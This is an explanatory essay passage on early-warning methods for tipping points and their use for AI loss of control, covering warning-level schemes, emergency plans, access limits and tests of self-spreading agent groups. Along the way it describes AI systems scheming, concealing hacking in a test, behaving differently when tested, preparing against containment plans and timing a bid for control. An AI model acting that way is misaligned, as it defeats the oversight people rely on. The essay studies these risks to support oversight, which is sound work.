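*Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping*, by Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026), presents a method that does not require the system's equations. Koopman theory describes a non-linear system with linear equations by tracking many functions of the measurements, such as their squares and past values. The analyst fits a linear model with a limited number of components and records its residual, which measures how badly the model predicts the next step. The residual grows near a bifurcation because random disturbances last longer and a few components describe the motion less well. For rate-induced tipping, the analyst adds the changing condition to the data, and the residual then grows when the equilibrium moves in ways the model does not capture.

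In simulations of rate-induced tipping, variance and autocorrelation rose whether or not the system tipped, but the residual rose much more in the runs that tipped. In the same study, two of ten runs of a NASA climate model ended with a much weaker Atlantic circulation. The residual rose markedly around 2150 in those two runs and stayed fairly small in the other eight.

These results are promising, but the simulations were a rather easy test. Conditions changed at least twice as fast in the runs that tipped as in those that did not. Because the method uses those conditions as an input, it may have partly detected the faster change instead of an approaching threshold. The Atlantic test by Ritchie and colleagues was stricter, because conditions changed on the same schedule in both groups of runs.

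Nathaniel and colleagues also show that the residual may not rise. If the fitted model describes the system and its conditions perfectly, the residual can stay at zero while the system falls behind. A rise can also be hard to interpret without similar runs that did not tip, and in the real world there is only one run.

To build a deep-learning classifier, researchers simulate many systems, label each run by whether it tipped, and train a neural network to distinguish the runs that tipped from those that didn't. The network can pick up patterns that variance and autocorrelation miss. In their review, Du Plessis and colleagues describe classifiers for bifurcation-, rate- and noise-induced tipping that give more correct alarms and fewer false ones than the standard indicators, in some cases with longer lead times. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) extends the approach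 to an Atlantic circulation model in which all three mechanisms act together. Its network estimates the probability of tipping in real time, without a lead time fixed in advance.

The main weakness of classifiers is that they tend to give false alarms on systems unlike those in their training data. Du Plessis and colleagues report that a newer technique helps networks trained only on bifurcations recognise the other two kinds of tipping with reasonable skill, but it still needs realistic examples of systems that tip and systems that don't.

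Even an accurate classifier can give mostly false alarms when tipping is rare. Suppose it catches 90% of transitions and gives a false alarm in 10% of safe periods. In a test where half the runs tip, 90% of its alarms are correct, but if only one period in 100 ends in tipping, about 8% of them are correct.

For transitions caused by rare chance events, Du Plessis and colleagues think the best available forecast may be a probability over a given period. They cite a study that estimated a 15% chance of a partial collapse of the Atlantic circulation over the next 100 years, using a simple model and an algorithm designed to find unlikely outcomes efficiently. Such an estimate can justify precautions even though it doesn't predict when a collapse would happen.

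No society has lost control of AI, so a classifier meant to warn of it would have to be trained on simulations, and it would learn whatever mechanism the modellers had assumed. A classifier might work better for small failures that researchers can repeat. They could run thousands of groups of AI agents, like those in the experiments on conformity, and train a classifier to predict which groups will settle on a harmful decision. That could warn a company about its own agents, but it would be little help in predicting what happens in the wider society.

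### Five warning levels

The proposals made for AI so far rely on observed behaviour instead. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. They list seven behaviours to watch for:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
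- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in new situations
- gradual drift away from intended behaviour

Reports of these behaviours determine one of five warning levels above a baseline of zero.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the behaviours observed |
| 1 | Seen only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that agree |
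| 3 | Repeated incidents with the same pattern in different uses |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, with several of the behaviours in one case, concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls no longer work and harm occurs on a large scale |

The scheme suits a gradual loss of control in which AI systems misbehave more and more, which its authors consider the most likely kind. It could also detect early failed attempts by impatient AIs. But all seven indicators describe AI systems, and none measures whether people could still do the work themselves or reverse an AI's decisions. A society could therefore lose control by becoming dependent on AI while the level stayed at 0. An accident could raise the level from 1 to 5 in a day, and the level would fall if an AI got better at hiding its aims.

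The number of incidents can also rise because more people use AI, even if AI has become no more dangerous. If ten times as many people use AI and the rate of misbehaviour stays the same, there will be ten times as many incidents and the level may rise.

Some cases are hard to classify, such as the hacking test in which Mythos 5 attacked a public software project. The agent's concealment belongs at Level 4, but it happened during a government test and did no known harm. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level.

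They acknowledge that by Level 4 the dangerous systems may already be in wide use, and that AI may act faster than people can respond. The top levels therefore describe a loss of control in progress more than they forecast one. A move from Level 2 to Level 3 would be a more useful warning, but nobody yet knows how often it would be a false alarm, because there are no past cases to check.

### Plans for an emergency without warning

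Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. Detection depends mainly on tests before release and monitoring by developers, but a model may behave differently in tests than in use. Openly available models are even harder to monitor because anyone can modify them with little oversight.

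They recommend agreeing on criteria for detecting a loss of control, rehearsing how to escalate a report, and preparing containment measures that people can use quickly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) provides a guide to the response itself, with plans matched to three classes of severity.

Emergency plans suit accidents and sudden shocks best, because they can help even when nobody predicted the event. They do little against slow erosion, because there may be no day on which anyone would declare an emergency. If AI capability outruns adaptation, a plan rehearsed on last year's models may fail on this year's. Against a deliberate bid for control, early detection is critical, because Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI has already gained control of significant resources. An AI that had read the plans could also prepare for them, so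 at least some containment measures should work even if the AI knows about them.

### Limits on what an AI can reach

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) goes furthest in preparing for a loss of control that comes without warning. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues think that researchers do not yet understand AI capabilities and tendencies well enough to base rules on them. They focus on three things people can control from outside: where an organisation uses an AI system, what tools and resources the system has, and what it is allowed to do with them. For example, an AI that schedules hospital appointments may need to read a calendar but not to change patients' prescriptions.

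They expect commercial and military pressure to loosen such limits over time, until society reaches what they call a state of vulnerability, in which at least one AI system has enough capability and access for a single trigger to cause a catastrophe. The trigger might be a misaligned goal or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. Society could stay in this state for years without anything going wrong, but each new model, tool or permission is another "roll of the dice", as Apollo Research puts it. If each change had a 1% chance of triggering a disaster, 70 changes would bring the chance of at least one disaster to about 50%.

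This resembles the fold with a kink, in which the threshold gets closer but recovery does not slow. A list of what each AI system can reach, and how quickly people could cut it off, would roughly measure the distance to the threshold. It could show growing danger even if every AI behaved perfectly.

Tight limits help most against accidents and bids for control, because they reduce the damage one failure can do and lower the chance that an AI's bid succeeds. They work even when nobody knows which of the two is coming. They help less against slow erosion, because a society could come to depend on thousands of AI systems that each have modest permissions. Stix and colleagues leave gradual human disempowerment out of their report because it is too uncertain. The limits also don't directly help people keep up with AI, although they can keep new capabilities out of critical uses until people have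 caught up.

The playbook also distinguishes between minor deviations, losses of control that are costly but containable, and human extinction, partly to keep people from "crying wolf" over small incidents. But small incidents are the only data available so far, so they are worth recording even though they fall short of a loss of control.

### Testing larger groups of agents

Crawley and Tanaka's proposal comes closest, among those for AI, to measuring a threshold before anyone crosses it. In their model of misaligned agents that spread to other computers, groups above a critical size grow and smaller ones die out. They propose testing groups of increasing size in a controlled environment, which they call ecological red teaming. Testers would measure how the chance of acquiring new computers rises with group size, how many agents each success adds, and how quickly defenders remove agents.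 Developers would then keep real deployments below the estimated threshold and repeat the tests for each new generation of models.

In one of their examples, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time and the threshold is at a success rate of 20%. Their formula gives the following rates:

| Agents | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 16 | 10% |
| 32 | 12% |
| 64 | 14% |
| 256 | 18% |
| 463 | 20% |

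Success rises so slowly with the number of agents that small tests would reveal little. Showing reliably that 32 agents do better than 16 would take roughly 3,300 attempts by each group. Comparing 16 agents with 256 would take only about 270 attempts by each group, but the larger group is much more expensive to run. Tests on this scale are possible, since other researchers have measured how success at reproducing software grows with the number of agents, in groups of up to 1,024.

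Such tests could warn of a local failure that might spread, including one set off by a sudden large deployment. They would not detect the erosion of human skills or institutions. They could also give false reassurance if the agents recognised the test and held back, or if the defenders in the test were better than those outside it. A developer should therefore stay well below the estimated threshold.

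### Waiting for better signals

One conclusion is that people should improve the warning signals before restricting AI much further. Restrictions reduce the useful work AI can do for as long as they last, for example by denying it access to a company's systems, and a good warning lets people impose them only when needed. Unnecessary restrictions can also reduce public support for necessary ones. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, similarly recommends that the United States government detect emerging risks, adapt policy in proportion to them and prepare for incidents, without overregulating.

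Better signals could also make agreement easier. Du Plessis and colleagues cite evidence that people cooperate less to avoid a threshold when they are less certain where it is. If that holds for AI, a credible estimate of where control fails might do more to help countries reach an agreement than another general warning. This is the best argument for waiting, but it depends on research producing such an estimate in time. Methods for rapidly changing systems are improving quickly, though the best results come from systems that researchers can simulate many times.

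### Setting margins in advance

The opposing view is that people should set limits now because a warning may never come, or may come too late to use. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that a warning must come early enough for people to decide on an action and for that action to take effect. An institution that needs 12 months to change its oversight gains little from three months' warning. A patient AI would also have a strong reason to act when people had the least time left to respond.

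A simple calculation shows how good a warning would have to be. Suppose a set of limits costs 1 unit a year and prevents all losses of control. Without the limits, there is a 1% chance each year of a loss of control that costs 1,000 units. The alternative is to impose the limits only after an alarm, for one year at a time. Suppose also that false alarms occur in 10% of safe years.

| Policy | Expected cost per year |
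|---|---|
| Permanent limits | 1.0 |
| Limits after an alarm that catches 95% of losses in time | 0.6 |
| Limits after an alarm that catches 90% in time | 1.1 |
| Limits after an alarm that catches 50% in time | 5.1 |
| No limits and no alarm | 10.0 |

With these invented figures, waiting for a warning is better only if the alarm catches at least 91% of losses of control in time. This threshold depends heavily on how much harm a loss of control would do. If it did only 50 units of harm, doing nothing would lead to an average of 0.5 units of harm a year, and permanent limits would not be worth having. If it were irreversible and affected everyone, the alarm would have to be nearly perfect.

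No warning scheme for AI has a measured detection rate, let alone one above 90%. That makes a strong case for adopting the easier safety margins now, which would be useful even if nobody lost control of AI. They include removing permissions that an AI does not need, rehearsing how to shut systems down, keeping groups of agents well below the sizes that testers have found safe, and making sure essential services can run without AI for a while. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, argues for investing in resilience partly because damaging AI incidents may become a permanent feature of life.

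More expensive limits, such as a halt to AI development lasting years, are harder to justify in this way, because the case for them depends on probabilities and costs that people dispute. Better monitoring could help settle some of those disputes, and could also show whether organisations were keeping to the limits they had already accepted.

Organisations should decide in advance what evidence would justify relaxing a limit. A record of safeguards that held up under realistic attack would be reasonable evidence. A year without incidents would be much weaker evidence, because it could also mean that a rare accident had not happened yet or that an AI was waiting to act.
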